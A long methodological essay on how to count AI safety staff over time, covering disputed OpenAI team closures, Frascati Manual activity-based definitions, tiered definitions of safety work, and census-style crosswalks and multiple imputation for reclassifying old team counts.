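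The dates show which team the wording describes. A copy of an OpenAI advert saved on 16 September 2024 already used it for the Alignment team, nine days before Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced Mission Alignment. The two teams then coexisted. In *Announcing*, a post about the launch of OpenAI's alignment research blog in December 2025, a researcher describes joining the Alignment team in January of that year. The blog's opening post, *Hello World*, invites applications to the Alignment and Safety Systems teams. Anyone who deleted the Alignment team from a headcount after reading "OpenAI disbands alignment team" would have removed a research group that was still hiring.

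It is less clear whether Mission Alignment did safety work. When the team was created, Weights & Biases' *More leadership changes at OpenAI* reported that Achiam would be responsible for keeping the company's culture and operations in line with its mission. When the team closed, OpenAI called it a support function that helped employees and the public understand the mission. Most of this sounds like internal communications rather than safety research. But the team was also due to take over projects from AGI Readiness, some of which may have been the kind of policy work that McAleese counts as non-technical safety. Its members could have spent anything from none to a good part of their time on safety.

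This uncertainty matters for a name-based count. If the compiler included the team because its name contained "alignment", the count drops by about seven when the team closes. It matters much less for an activity-based count. OpenAI's spokesperson said the members were doing similar work in their new roles. If so, the count doesn't change, because any safety work they did before has continued, and if they did none, they should never have been counted. This reasoning depends entirely on the spokesperson's statement, and the spokesperson couldn't say which teams the members had joined.

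### Preparedness and the two codings

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied it, and a spokesperson said that research leads for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, the head of safety. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) originally repeated the Financial Times report. After OpenAI's denial, Engadget apologized and concluded that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer headed the team.

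The two accounts largely agree on the facts. The Financial Times reported that senior staff in existing teams had taken responsibility for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The Next Web, which added a correction above its article, noted that this was not in dispute. It also wrote that nobody seemed to have lost a job, and that Scandinaro was staying at OpenAI to work on the implications of self-improving AI. The disagreement is about whether people who work on separate risks under separate leads, with no shared head, are still a team.

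| Field | Press coding | Company coding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Event type | Dissolution with reassignment | Change of head |
| Successors | Existing teams, by type of risk | None, because the team continues |
| Staff affected | The whole team | One |
| Change in a name-based count | Minus the whole team | None |
| Change in an activity-based count | None, if everyone continues the same work | None |

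Even Scandinaro's move may not change an activity-based count. Another OpenAI job advert, *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety*, describes safety research on self-improving AI as Preparedness team work. If the new job involves that kind of research, Scandinaro has moved from managing Preparedness work to doing it.

The other evidence is weak in both directions. OpenAI's job advert *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations* still described a Preparedness team within Safety Systems in a copy saved on 10 August, after the supposed closure, but companies often leave old adverts online. OpenAI's statement to Obsolete in April 2025 supports the press coding. It said that preparedness work was spread over several teams, covering capabilities, evaluations and safety mitigations. That fits the Financial Times account well, but it also means the dispersal may have happened more than a year before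 July 2026.

Some sort of team existed in between. When OpenAI advertised for a new head of Preparedness, it promised "a small, high-impact team" and close work with colleagues across Safety Systems. Scandinaro came from Anthropic to take the job in February 2026. Perhaps a small core team existed throughout, and people elsewhere always did most of the work. In that case, the press coding would remove only the core team from the count, because the others were never in a team called Preparedness.

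The stated reasons also don't show whether the team was closed or had only lost its leader. Reports described the change as streamlining before OpenAI's stock market listing. According to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of integrating research, safety and security more deeply with model development.

Deciding by counting articles would be a mistake, because Engadget, The Next Web and CTech all relied on the same Financial Times report and so count as one source. CTech's article also calls AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment predecessors of Preparedness, although Preparedness is older than Mission Alignment. An AI-generated entry in an incident database, OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident*, presents the dissolution as fact and doesn't mention the denial.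 Anyone who built an event record from that database would adopt the press's coding without knowing there was another.

The best solution is to keep both codings. The compiler gives the event one identifier and two rows, and calculates the headcount series once with each row. Suppose a company has 100 people in named safety teams, 15 of them in a team whose closure is in dispute. If nothing else happens that year, the count is 85 under the press coding and 100 under the company coding. The midpoint, 92.5, would be wrong whichever account is right. If the company hires ten people into its other safety teams, the two counts rise to 95 and 110. Both series show the ten hires, so the dispute affects only comparisons between a date before the event and a date after it.

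Someone who needs a single main series could reasonably use the company coding for a name-based count, since OpenAI insists that Preparedness still exists. But a team can keep its name after its work has stopped, so the press coding should appear next to it. Each disputed event doubles the number of possible series, so five would produce 32. A report is easier to read if it publishes only the lowest and highest series and names the events responsible for the gap.

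If new evidence settles the dispute, the compiler should mark the disproved row as withdrawn, with a date, rather than delete it, so that readers can still reproduce earlier figures. Saving a copy of every source also helps. The headline of Engadget's article is now the opposite of what the article first reported, and someone who had recorded only the link would have trouble explaining the original entry.

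### Cases from Google DeepMind and Microsoft

A merger can raise a name-based count as well as lower it. In February 2024 Google DeepMind combined existing safety teams and some new groups into an organization called AI Safety and Alignment. If one of the existing teams had twenty members and a name that didn't mention safety, a name-based count would have missed them in January and included them in March, although their work hadn't changed. The new groups are harder to classify because their members could be recruits, researchers who had switched to safety work, or people already doing it. The event record should therefore list each group in the new organization separately.

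Microsoft's ethics and society team, which helped product designers anticipate harm from AI, shrank first through reassignment and then through layoffs. It had about 30 members at its peak in 2020. A reorganization in October 2022 reduced it to about seven, mostly by transferring people to other parts of the company. Press reports in March 2023 said that Microsoft had laid off the entire team, which was true, but only the remaining seven lost their jobs. Someone who compared 2020 with 2023 and relied on the headline would record 30 layoffs, more than four times the real number. Microsoft replied that it still had an Office of Responsible AI and had added people to responsible AI work in its product teams.

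This history needs two entries because the two events affect an activity-based count differently. The seven people laid off are departures if their work counted as safety. The roughly 23 who left the team earlier may have continued their work elsewhere in Microsoft, dropped it, or left the company for ordinary reasons.

### Why statistical tests can't date the breaks

The tests economists use to find structural breaks in a series from the numbers alone don't work on safety headcounts, mainly because the series are too short. A compiler therefore has to search news reports and job adverts for evidence of reorganizations.

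The Chow test, which the economist Gregory Chow published in 1960, checks for a break at a date chosen in advance. The analyst fits one straight line to all *n* years, then separate lines to the years before and after the suspected break. Each fit leaves a residual sum of squares, *RSS*, which measures how far the points lie from the line. The test statistic is:

***F* = [(*RSS*ₐₗₗ − *RSS*₁ − *RSS*₂) / *k*] / [(*RSS*₁ + *RSS*₂) / (*n* − 2*k*)]**

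Here *k* is the number of parameters in each line, which is two (a starting level and a slope). A large *F* means two lines fit much better than one. The threshold for a large *F* depends on *n* − 2*k*, the number of data points left over after fitting both lines.

| Yearly counts | Points left over | *F* needed at the 5% level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0 | Test impossible |
| 5 | 1 | 199.5 |
| 6 | 2 | 19.0 |
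| 8 | 4 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 6 | 5.1 |
| 100 | 96 | 3.1 |

One count a year from 2023 to 2026 gives four points. With two points on each side of the break, two lines always fit exactly, leaving no error to judge the fit by. Five points make the test possible in principle, but the two-line fit would have to be almost perfect.

Eight annual headcounts are still too few to detect the breaks that matter here. Suppose a safety headcount grows along a straight line, with random variation that has a standard deviation of ten people, and a reorganization shifts the level after the fourth year. Even a simpler version of the test, which assumes that the slope stays the same, would detect a shift of 20 people only about one time in five. An 80% chance of detection would require a shift of about 50 people, which may well be more than the whole team. Over eight years, a sudden step looks much like a steady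 rise, so the fitted line accounts for most of the shift.

The method of Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron doesn't need a date in advance. It tries every way of dividing the series into segments and picks the one with the smallest total residuals. Each segment needs at least three points, because a line fits any two exactly. The method can therefore find at most one break in eight yearly counts, after the third, fourth or fifth year, whereas OpenAI had ten events in about three years. Searching over many dates also makes random variation more likely to look like a break, so the method requires stronger evidence than a test at a single date. Statisticians worked out its thresholds for long series.

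Monthly counts from online profiles would provide more data points, but each would add less information than an independent count. Most people on a team in March are still there in April, so an error in one month's count tends to carry over to the next. People also update their profiles at different times, so a sudden reorganization appears in the counts as a gradual decline over several months.

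Even with plenty of data, a test would show only that the level had changed. Renaming a team of 20 and laying off a team of 20 produce the same drop in a name-based count. Yearly data also can't separate events within a year. Superalignment ended in May 2024 and AGI Readiness in October, so both fall between the same two January counts. A dated memo or news report can distinguish these events, even if its staff count is slightly off.

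Headcounts are still useful for checking whether the record is complete. If a count jumps by 30 in a year with no recorded event, the compiler should look for an unreported renaming and check whether their own source or definition changed that year.

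## Defining safety work by activity, as R&D statistics do

An event record shows when a company's teams changed, but a compiler also needs a fixed rule for deciding who does safety work. Government statisticians faced the same problem with research and development (R&D) around 1960, when many countries began to survey it and found that their scope, methods and concepts differed too much for comparison. In June 1963 national experts met in Frascati, Italy, and accepted a common standard, now known as the *Frascati Manual*. The OECD has revised it six times since, most recently in 2015. The *Frascati Manual* counts people by the work they do, whatever their department, and a definition of safety work can do the same.

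### Why R&D statistics ignore departments

The OECD defines R&D as creative and systematic work to increase the stock of knowledge and to devise new applications of it. The definition doesn't mention departments, which are a poor guide to where R&D happens. Small engineering firms usually have no R&D department and do their research under the heading "design and drawing". Banks and other service companies sometimes don't recognize that they do R&D. A count of departments would miss this work, and it would include the routine testing and quality control that research units do for the rest of the company. Under the OECD's rule, a research unit's side activities count only if they mainly serve R&D.

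To qualify as R&D, an activity has to meet five criteria at once.

| Criterion | Requirement | Work that fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Novel | Aims at findings that are new to the firm and its industry | Reverse-engineering a competitor's product |
| Creative | Rests on original ideas or hypotheses | A routine change to a product |
| Uncertain | Nobody can be sure of the result, cost or time in advance | Building a pre-production unit to get a certificate |
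| Systematic | Follows a plan and a budget, with records | Tinkering without a plan or notes |
| Transferable or reproducible | Other researchers could use or repeat the results | Know-how that stays in one person's head |

The same task can count as R&D in one project but not in another. A blood test at a medical check-up isn't R&D, but a special programme of blood tests for patients on a new drug is. Because checking every project would take too long, the OECD allows compilers to assume that most projects at research institutes and research universities qualify. Businesses still need closer checks. Someone compiling AI safety headcounts could likewise accept a dedicated alignment research team as a whole and check individual projects only for product teams.

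For borderline work, the OECD lists common activities and marks each one as include, exclude or split. Prototypes are R&D until testing is complete. Industrial design is split between design for research and design for production. Routine tests are excluded, even if R&D staff run them, but inventing a better test is included. Fixing faults after a product goes on sale is excluded unless a fault requires new research. By convention, phases 1 to 3 of clinical trials count as R&D, while phase 4, which comes after approval, counts only if it leads to a further scientific or technological advance. That line is somewhat arbitrary, but everyone can apply it the same way, which makes it better for a time series than a subtler rule that people interpret differently every year.

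### Which people count, and for how much

The OECD wants statisticians to classify R&D personnel by the task they actually do rather than by job title, since someone with a contract as a researcher may work as a technician on a particular project. Support staff count if they serve R&D directly. An accountant who works only for one research team counts, but the general accounting branch, canteen staff, cleaners and security guards don't.

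The OECD also separates internal personnel, who are on the organization's own staff, from external personnel, who work inside its projects without being employed there. Three freelance red-teamers who join an AI developer's evaluation team, for example, are external personnel. If the company instead pays an outside laboratory to run a test, it has bought a service, and the laboratory's staff belong in the laboratory's own count. Counting internal and external personnel separately avoids a false trend if the company later gives the three freelancers permanent jobs. Internal personnel rise by three, external personnel fall by three, and the total stays the same.

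To estimate a total in FTEs, OECD uses the hours that people actually spend on R&D:

**FTE = full-time R&D staff + (hours other staff spend on R&D ÷ normal full-time hours per person)**

If a normal working year is 1,800 hours, 12 full-time researchers and 9,000 hours from other employees add up to 12 + 9,000/1,800 = 17 FTE. Nobody can count for more than one FTE, so a researcher who works 60-hour weeks adds no more than a colleague who works 40. The OECD also recommends excluding people who spend less than a tenth of the year on R&D, or about 20 working days, from both FTE and headcount.

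That cut-off keeps trivial contributions out, but it could distort a safety count. If 1,000 engineers each spend 9% of their time on safety, the rule excludes 90 FTEs. If they each spend 10% the next year, the count rises by 100 FTEs, although the actual work has grown by only ten. A compiler who uses the threshold should therefore also estimate the excluded time, at least roughly.

### What changed between the 2002 and 2015 editions

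The OECD states that its 2015 definitions of R&D "do not differ in substance" from those in earlier editions. The five criteria were effectively in the 2002 edition, though not in one place.

The guidance on applying the definition changed more. The OECD clarified how people counting staff should distinguish external personnel from employees and how they should treat doctoral and master's students. Doctoral students whom a university pays to do research are internal personnel. Those who work on the university's research with outside money, or none, are external. Students who do only their own independent research are not counted. The 2015 edition also gives more detailed advice in separate chapters for businesses, government, higher education and non-profits.

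Clearer guidance can change a series even when the definition stays the same. If a university had always left out 40 doctoral students with outside grants and adds them after reading the new guidance, its count of R&D personnel rises by 40, though nobody has started new research. OECD tried to minimize such revisions but warned that some countries might need them. The manual isn't binding, and OECD says that differences in how countries apply its definitions are a major reason their figures are hard to compare. Better coverage can also raise the figures, as it did when Britain revised its estimates of business R&D.

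Someone compiling safety headcounts can raise the total in the same way by starting to ask companies about contractors, so the guidance and the list of sources need as much care as the definition.

### A definition of safety work

The five R&D criteria don't suit safety work, because they test whether something is research. Running an established test for dangerous biological knowledge before every release is routine, so it fails on novelty, but it is plainly safety work. A compiler can borrow the manual's form and replace the test:

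*Safety work is work that people do mainly to reduce the harm AI models could cause, whether through misuse, through malfunction or by pursuing goals that nobody gave them.*

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) uses a narrower definition in its survey of papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It covers research that helps to develop AI systems unlikely to pose large-scale misuse or accident risks. This definition suits a study of technical research, but anyone counting staff must also decide how to classify people who investigate fraud or write rules for users.

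The hard part is judging the work's purpose. Companies gain from describing their work as safety, so their own descriptions aren't enough. It helps to ask what the work would have to achieve for managers to consider it a success. A filter that stops people from getting help with biological weapons has done its job even if it makes the product no more popular. But if a new training method makes a chatbot slightly safer and customers like it less, the project has probably failed, and it belongs to product development.

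People count if they contribute directly to safety work, and managers count for the share of their time they spend on it. Otherwise, the head of a combined research and safety division, for example, would count as a whole safety employee or not at all. Payroll, general computing and keeping the service online do not count.

Because people disagree about how wide safety should be, the definition has three nested tiers. Each total includes the tiers above it.

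| Tier | What it adds | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Core | Alignment and interpretability research | Studying deception in models, finding ways to supervise models whose work people can't easily check |
| Extended | Dangerous-capability evaluations and safeguards | Testing for help with weapons, red-teaming, filters that block dangerous requests |
| Broad | Usage policy and trust and safety | Writing rules for users, investigating abuse, reducing discriminatory outputs |

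The choice of tier can change the count substantially. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences and found 2,182 on AI safety. By subject, about 1,347 of these (62%) would fall in the core tier and 807 in the extended tier. The remaining 28 are on policy, forecasting and AI welfare. A compiler who switched from extended to core would lose more than a third of this collection, though the proportions at a company could be quite different from those in conference papers.

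Trust and safety is nearly absent from those figures because Silva deliberately used a narrow definition, modelled on the catastrophic risks in AI developers' safety frameworks. Most research on discrimination and privacy went into a separate ethics category with 4,226 papers. Including that whole category would nearly triple the total.

Silva objects on moral grounds that the narrow definition treats catastrophic misuse as a safety problem but harm to Black people as mere bias. None of the 2,182 safety papers named Black or African-diaspora communities in their abstracts. Silva acknowledges that some of the separation between safety and research on race follows from the definition, so the analysis also examined the words papers used for racial harm. Only 3 of 254 papers focused on race described racial harm in safety terms. A headcount can't settle whose harm should count as a safety problem,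 but its compilers can put work on discrimination in the broad tier and publish all three totals, so that readers who reject the narrow scope have a figure to use.

### Borderline cases

| Work | Treatment | What to count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training models to follow instructions | Exclude | Only research on supervision, and training to refuse dangerous requests |
| Security | Exclude | Nothing, but list staff who protect models from theft separately |
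| Model behaviour | Split | Honesty and manipulation, but not tone or personality |
| Evaluations that also guide product development | Split | Tests that inform release decisions or safeguards |

Instruction-following is the most important of these cases, at least for published research. Delaney and colleagues put 31 of their 80 papers (39%) in a category for better use of human feedback. Excluding that category would leave 49 papers and raise interpretability's share from 24% to 39% with no additional interpretability research. The category is very mixed. It includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training. Researchers first developed this as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots much more useful. The category also includes debate, a more speculative method in which two AI systems criticize each other's arguments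 in front of a human judge.

The *Frascati Manual*'s treatment of pilot plants is a sensible precedent. A pilot plant counts as R&D while its main purpose is to gain experience and data, even if the company sells what it produces. Once it switches to normal commercial production, the OECD stops counting it, even if people still call it a pilot plant. Ordinary instruction training has made the same switch from research to production, so an engineer who uses it to make a chatbot more helpful does product work. A researcher who studies how to supervise a model more capable than its supervisors belongs in the core tier.

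Security staff are hard to classify because a stolen model could do a lot of harm. Delaney and colleagues treated protection against model theft as a separate topic and left it out of their definition. A company would also guard its models for commercial reasons, so it seems better to exclude these staff from all three tiers and list them separately. People who test whether a model can hack other systems also work on cybersecurity, but they belong in the extended tier because they evaluate a dangerous capability.

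Model-behaviour teams shape how a chatbot talks to people. Making it funnier or less wordy is product work, while stopping it from telling users what they want to hear is closer to safety work. Delaney and colleagues categorise research on the latter as "honest AI". If one person does both, the compiler should split their time between product and safety.

Evaluations can help product teams because a tester often has to make a model better at a task to find out how dangerous it could become. Delaney and colleagues give the example of testing whether AI systems can copy themselves and operate independently, which might also help someone build better agents. Such a test still counts as safety work if the company runs it to decide whether to release a model or what safeguards to add, but a coding benchmark that engineers use only to choose which version to sell does not.

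### Work that serves safety and capability at once

The main objection to any purpose test is that much of this work has two purposes. Delaney and colleagues write that there is no clear boundary between safety and capabilities research. Interpretability research could reveal whether a model is deceptive and also help engineers build a stronger one. If such cases are common, the total depends heavily on how the compiler counts them.

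One answer is to assign everything by its primary purpose, as Delaney and colleagues did by giving each paper the single category that fitted best. This is simple, and often the only option for outsiders who know little more than a person's job title. But it makes the count very sensitive to small changes, because if a team goes from slightly more safety than product work to slightly less, all its members drop out of the count.

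Judging the primary purpose is also less reliable than it looks. Silva had a language model rate whether safety or ethics was a side note, an equal goal or the main goal of each paper, and dropped papers where it was a side note. A second model agreed on whether to keep or drop 85% of the papers. Since most papers passed, the two would have agreed on roughly 72% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and normally runs from 0 to 1, was only 0.46. A human reviewer sided with the original model in 29 of 34 disagreements, which supports the original ratings, though the reviewer was one of the study's authors. Coders who have only job titles will probably agree less often, so two people should independently code at least a sample of the staff.

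Splitting people's time avoids the sudden jumps and follows the FTE rule for R&D. It works well for an engineer who tests for dangerous capabilities on Mondays and Tuesdays and improves the product for the rest of the week, but badly when the same hour serves both purposes. Someone who trains a model to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests in a single process can't say how many minutes went to safety, so entering 50% would only be a convention, though it would look precise.

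The remaining option is a separate dual-purpose category. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) uses one for papers that overlap between safety and ethics. Of 6,442 papers, 2,874 matched only safety keywords and 609 matched keywords from both fields. Safety's share is 44.6% if the mixed papers don't count as safety and 54.1% if they do. Safety work at AI companies could overlap much more with capabilities research. Such a category can also grow easily. Under this method, a paper with nine safety keywords and one ethics keyword counts as mixed. A headcount should use the category only when there is evidence that both purposes are important.

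A hypothetical company shows how the three answers differ. Thirty people do only safety work. Twenty train models to be both helpful and safe, and their managers put the emphasis on safety at 55% in the first year and 45% in the second. Ten engineers spend two days a week on safety evaluations and three on the product.

| Method | First year | Second year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Primary purpose | 50 people | 30 people |
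| Split time | 45 FTEs | 43 FTEs |
| Dual-purpose category | 30 safety, 30 dual-purpose | 30 safety, 30 dual-purpose |
| Split separable time, list the rest as dual-purpose | 34 safety FTEs, 20 dual-purpose | 34 safety FTEs, 20 dual-purpose |

A small shift in emphasis cuts the primary-purpose count by 40%. The dual-purpose count doesn't change, which is a weakness if the shift continues for several years. Splitting all staff time by activity gives the most plausible trend, but outsiders would have to guess the percentages.

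The combination in the last row is probably the best choice for a main series. It divides people's time between tasks they do separately and reports inseparable work on its own line. The safety total is then 34 without the dual-purpose work and 54 with it. The separate line also helps when a company moves safety staff into product development. If their work becomes inseparable from improving the product, they move from safety to dual-purpose, and readers can see the shift without having to judge whether it is good or bad.

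### Version numbers for definitions

Compilers should publish every count with the version number of the definition they used, much as R&D statisticians refer to an edition of the *Frascati Manual*. Two-part version numbers work well, with the first part changing when the compiler deliberately starts or stops counting some kind of work and the second when the compiler only clarifies the guidance.

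| Version | Change | Expected effect on the same staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | First published definition | None |
| 1.1 | Guidance explains that freelancers inside a team are external staff | None, if earlier coders already did this |
| 2.0 | Staff who protect models from theft join the extended tier | The count rises |

The students in the Frascati example show why the compiler should test even a clarification. Before publishing version 1.1, the compiler can recode a sample of last year's staff under both the old and new versions. If the totals differ by more than coders normally disagree, the new version should be numbered 2.0 and needs a crosswalk. The list of companies and the sources should have their own dates, since they can change even if the definition doesn't. A full label might read "extended tier, definition 1.1, company list of June 2026".

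The version of the method used to apply the definition should be recorded as well. Silva used one version of a language model to screen papers and another to code them, and names both. Replacing either could change the results even if the definition stayed the same.

As with the event record, old versions should stay available after a correction. Delaney and colleagues found that faulty code had excluded some relevant papers, and in September 2024 they published a corrected version with a note explaining how to find the original. The corrected version gives 19 papers on mechanistic interpretability in its results but 17 in a later passage, perhaps left over from the first version. Anyone who quotes 17 needs to know which version it came from.

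## Converting old team categories into new ones

When a definition changes or a company reorganizes, the compiler is left with old counts in categories that no longer exist. The compiler can convert them with a crosswalk, a table that gives the share of each old category that belongs in each new one. Government statisticians build crosswalks for occupations because they revise their occupation lists about once a decade, and the US Census Bureau has published conversion rates with its new lists since 1960. The same method works for safety teams, although someone studying an AI developer may have to estimate the shares from ten people, while government statisticians can use thousands.

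### Which changes need weights

In 2018 the Census Bureau replaced the list of occupations it had used since 2010. According to the Bureau's guide, *Recent Changes in the Census Industry and Occupation Classification Systems* (Beckhusen 2020), the revision deleted 125 occupations and added 155, for a total of 570. In Britain, ONS increased the number of detailed occupations from 369 to 412 when it replaced its Standard Occupational Classification of 2010 (SOC 2010) with SOC 2020. The changes in both countries take three forms.

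| Form | US example | UK example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One-to-one | Stock clerks and order fillers became stockers and order fillers, in a different major group | IT and telecommunications directors became IT directors |
| Many-to-one | Shoe repairers and shoe machine operators became shoe and leather workers | Air traffic controllers joined pilots and flight engineers |
| One-to-many | Psychologists became clinical and counseling, school, and other psychologists | Nannies and au pairs separated from childminders |

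In a one-to-one or many-to-one change, 100% of each old category moves to a single new one, so the analyst only has to relabel the old counts or add them up. A one-to-many change requires an estimate of how each old count divides among the new categories. For example, the Census Bureau counted 113,284 psychologists working full time all year in 2010, but that count doesn't separate out those who worked in schools.

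Even when 100% of an old category moves into a new one, the comparison can be incomplete because the new category may also include people from elsewhere. All gaming managers became entertainment and recreation managers in 2018, but so did some people from the leftover category "managers, all other". Someone who converted only the gaming managers would mistake those additional people for growth. The leftover category kept its title but lost its project managers, so its counts before and after 2018 aren't comparable either. Safety teams can have the same problem when they keep their name but hand some of their work to another team.

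### The formula and dual coding

The conversion adds up contributions from every old category:

**count in new category *j* = sum over all old categories *i* of (share of *i* that belongs in *j*) × (count in *i*)**

The shares of each old category must add up to 100%. The conversion then moves people between categories without creating or losing any.

Statisticians estimate the shares by dual coding, which means classifying the same people under both schemes from the same information. The Census Bureau selected all respondents to its 2014 to 2017 American Community Surveys who were in the 56 old occupations that needed weights. Software and clerks then used their written job descriptions to assign each person a code from the new list. This produced 2,038,000 dual-coded cases, or about 36,000 per old occupation. Each share is the proportion of an old occupation's cases that received a given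 new code.

Beckhusen applies the shares to the psychologists of 2010:

| New occupation | Share | 2010 count, converted | 2018 count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinical and counseling psychologists | 15.9% | 18,023 | 15,902 |
| School psychologists | 20.5% | 23,212 | 29,534 |
| Other psychologists | 63.6% | 72,049 | 86,636 |

The number of school psychologists seems to have grown by 27%. The number of clinical and counseling psychologists fell by 12%, but that drop of about 2,100 people is within the combined margin of error of about 2,300, so it could be noise.

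A new category often combines parts of several old ones. Project management specialists had no code of their own before 2018. To estimate how many there were in 2015, Beckhusen adds 14% of the 3.7 million "managers, all other", 7.1% of a group of business specialists and 0.6% of a group of computer workers. The total is 535,225, compared with 647,053 in 2018.

Beckhusen gives the 2015 estimate a margin of error of 4,051, because the calculation treats the shares as exact. Over 96% of the estimate comes from the managers. If their true share in 2015 was 13% instead of 14%, the estimate is about 36,800 too high, nine times the published margin. Using this method for safety teams therefore requires a separate calculation of the error in the shares.

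Britain's dual-coded samples are much smaller. ONS recoded survey responses from January 2014 to September 2016, along with a 1% sample of working people and jobseekers from the 2011 census. Among the survey's marketing and sales directors, ONS reclassified 0.18% of the men and 1.97% of the women as public relations and communications directors. That was one man out of 569 and four women out of 203. In the census sample, the share for women was 1.16%, or six out of 519. ONS sensibly tells users to treat such shares only as a guide to what they will find in their own data.

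ONS publishes tables showing where each old group's members went and tables showing where each new group's members came from, and it is easy to use the wrong one. In the survey data, 59% of the new group of community and civil enforcement occupations came from a large old group, elementary administration and service occupations. That doesn't mean 59% of the old group moved. Similarly, suppose six of the ten people on an AI developer's new safeguards team came from a trust and safety team of 60. Those six are 60% of the new team but only 10% of the old one, and the formula uses the 10%.

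### Fixed weights, coarser categories and imputation

The simplest method is to multiply old counts by fixed shares, as in the psychologist example. It needs only totals, so it works on published tables. However, an average share may not fit every group. Among psychologists with advanced degrees, the Census Bureau assigned 23.5% of the women but only 14.0% of the men to school psychology. Applying the overall 20.5% to a group of men would overstate the number of school psychologists. The Bureau therefore recommends separate shares by sex and education wherever the data allow. Similarly, an analyst could use separate shares for a safety team's researchers and operations staff, for example, if enough people are known in each group.

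The second option is to avoid weights by using categories so broad that people rarely move between them. The economist David Dorn did this for US census occupations with occ1990dd, a scheme that merges detailed codes into categories that can be followed over time. *Data Appendix* (Deming, Ong and Summers, 2024) compares American jobs from 1880 to 2022 using the method that Dorn and David Autor published in 2013. Covering such a long period meant giving up detail and comparing only broad groups, such as management.

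If a company moves staff only between safety teams, such as alignment, evaluations and policy, a single category for all safety teams keeps headcounts comparable before and after the change. But if it spreads safety staff across product teams, the only category that contains all of them both before and after is the whole company, and a count of all employees is useless for studying safety.

Some harmonized schemes keep more detail by sending each old category to its most common destination. IPUMS, a project that makes census and survey data comparable, combines some categories in its 1990-based scheme and assigns others this way. *Harmonizing the 2010 and 2002 Census Occupation Coding Schemes* (Williams and Flood, 2020) quotes the example of gaming managers. Under the 1990 codes, 65% would have been managers of food and lodging establishments and 35% managers of service organizations, but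 IPUMS assigns all of them to food and lodging. If a safety team of 20 split the same way, this rule would put all 20 people in one category, when the best estimate is 13 in one and 7 in the other. The error grows with team size, so this is a poor rule for a fast-growing company.

Multiple imputation instead assigns a new category to each person, several times over, so that the differences between the versions show how uncertain the assignments are. Its best-known use in this field is Clogg, Rubin and colleagues (1991), in *Multiple Imputation of Industry and Occupation Codes in Census Public-Use Samples*. The project converted records from the 1970 US census to the occupation and industry codes of 1980. Coding millions of records by hand would have cost too much. Weidman (1989), in *Industry and Occupation Imputation*, describes how the team did it:

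1. They obtained a random sample of 127,125 census records with codes under both schemes.
2. For each old code that had more than one destination, they fitted models that predict a person's new code from characteristics such as sex, race, age, education and hours worked.
3. They drew five sets of model parameters at random from the range that the data supported.
4. With each set, they calculated every person's probabilities and drew a new code at random, so about 1.7 million records received five possible codes each.

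Each model makes a yes-or-no prediction. For people in the library industry, the dual-coded sample had 189 cases in one new code, eight in another, three in a third and two in a fourth. One model separated the 189 from the other 13, another separated the eight from the remaining five, and a final one separated the three from the two. The probability of a "yes" is:

***P* = exp(*xβ*) / (1 + exp(*xβ*))**

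Here *x* stands for the person's characteristics and *β* for the parameters. Drawing five versions of *β* is essential because, if the team had used only the best estimate, the five codes would have reflected the randomness in each person's assignment but not the uncertainty about the probabilities.

An analyst runs the same calculation on each of the *m* completed datasets and averages the results. The variance of that average has two parts:

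***T* = *W* + (1 + 1/*m*) × *B***

*W* is the average of the ordinary sampling variances, and *B* is the variance between the *m* results. Suppose a compiler has a complete list of a safety team, so that *W* is zero, and five imputations put 9, 11, 12, 13 and 15 people in core safety research. The average is 12, *B* is 5, and *T* is 1.2 × 5 = 6, which gives a standard error of about 2.4 people. A compiler who ran only one imputation might report 15 without knowing that another could easily have given 11. *Analyses of Public Use Decennial Census Data* (Schenker, Treiman and Weidman, 1993) gives examples from the census project of how much a single imputation understates the variability.

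Imputation needs a record for every person, which published totals don't provide. It also works poorly with few observations. Each industry model in the census project divided people into 2,304 combinations of characteristics, and some models had as few as four observations. To compensate, the researchers added a small fraction of an artificial observation to every combination, which pulls the estimates towards the overall share. With ten known members of a safety team, the estimates would probably depend mostly on the artificial data and be little better than a fixed weight.

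### When the shares drift

All these methods can fail if the true shares change after the year of the dual coding, or were different before it. ONS warns that shares from historical dual coding can give misleading and inaccurate estimates when users apply them to other periods. With a fixed weight, the error in a converted count is easy to write down:

**error = count in that year × (share used − true share in that year)**

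The American figures for psychologists give some idea of the size of the drift. In 2018, 12.0% of full-time, year-round psychologists had the clinical and counseling code, compared with the 15.9% the Census Bureau had estimated from the previous four years. Sampling error in the 2018 survey is probably too small to explain the whole gap. But the comparison isn't perfect evidence of drift, because the 15.9% appears to include part-time psychologists, and clerks may have applied the new codes a little differently in regular use. The psychologist example also applies shares from 2014–2017 to years as early as 2010, when there was no published count to check them against.

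AI developers change much faster than the psychology profession. Suppose a safety team had 20 members in 2023, all doing alignment research, and by 2025 had hired 40 more people to test models for dangerous abilities. A compiler who dual-codes the team in 2025 finds that a third of its members do alignment research. Applying that share to the 2023 team gives about seven alignment researchers instead of 20. The converted series then shows the number of alignment researchers tripling in two years, though it stayed at 20.

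Separate shares or imputation would help if the drift came from a change in the mix of staff that the compiler can observe. In the example, if everyone with the title "research scientist" did alignment research in both years, shares by job title would give the right answer. They wouldn't help if research scientists had moved from alignment to testing. A broad category that includes both alignment and testing is unaffected either way, because its total doesn't depend on the shares.

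The best protection against changing shares is to dual-code the team at two dates, ideally near the beginning and end of the old series. If the shares are similar, one set of weights is probably enough. If they differ, the compiler can shift gradually from one set of weights to the other over the years between, or publish the results from both sets as a range. If only one date can be dual-coded, it should be as close as possible to the reorganization, because the old and new counts have to join there.

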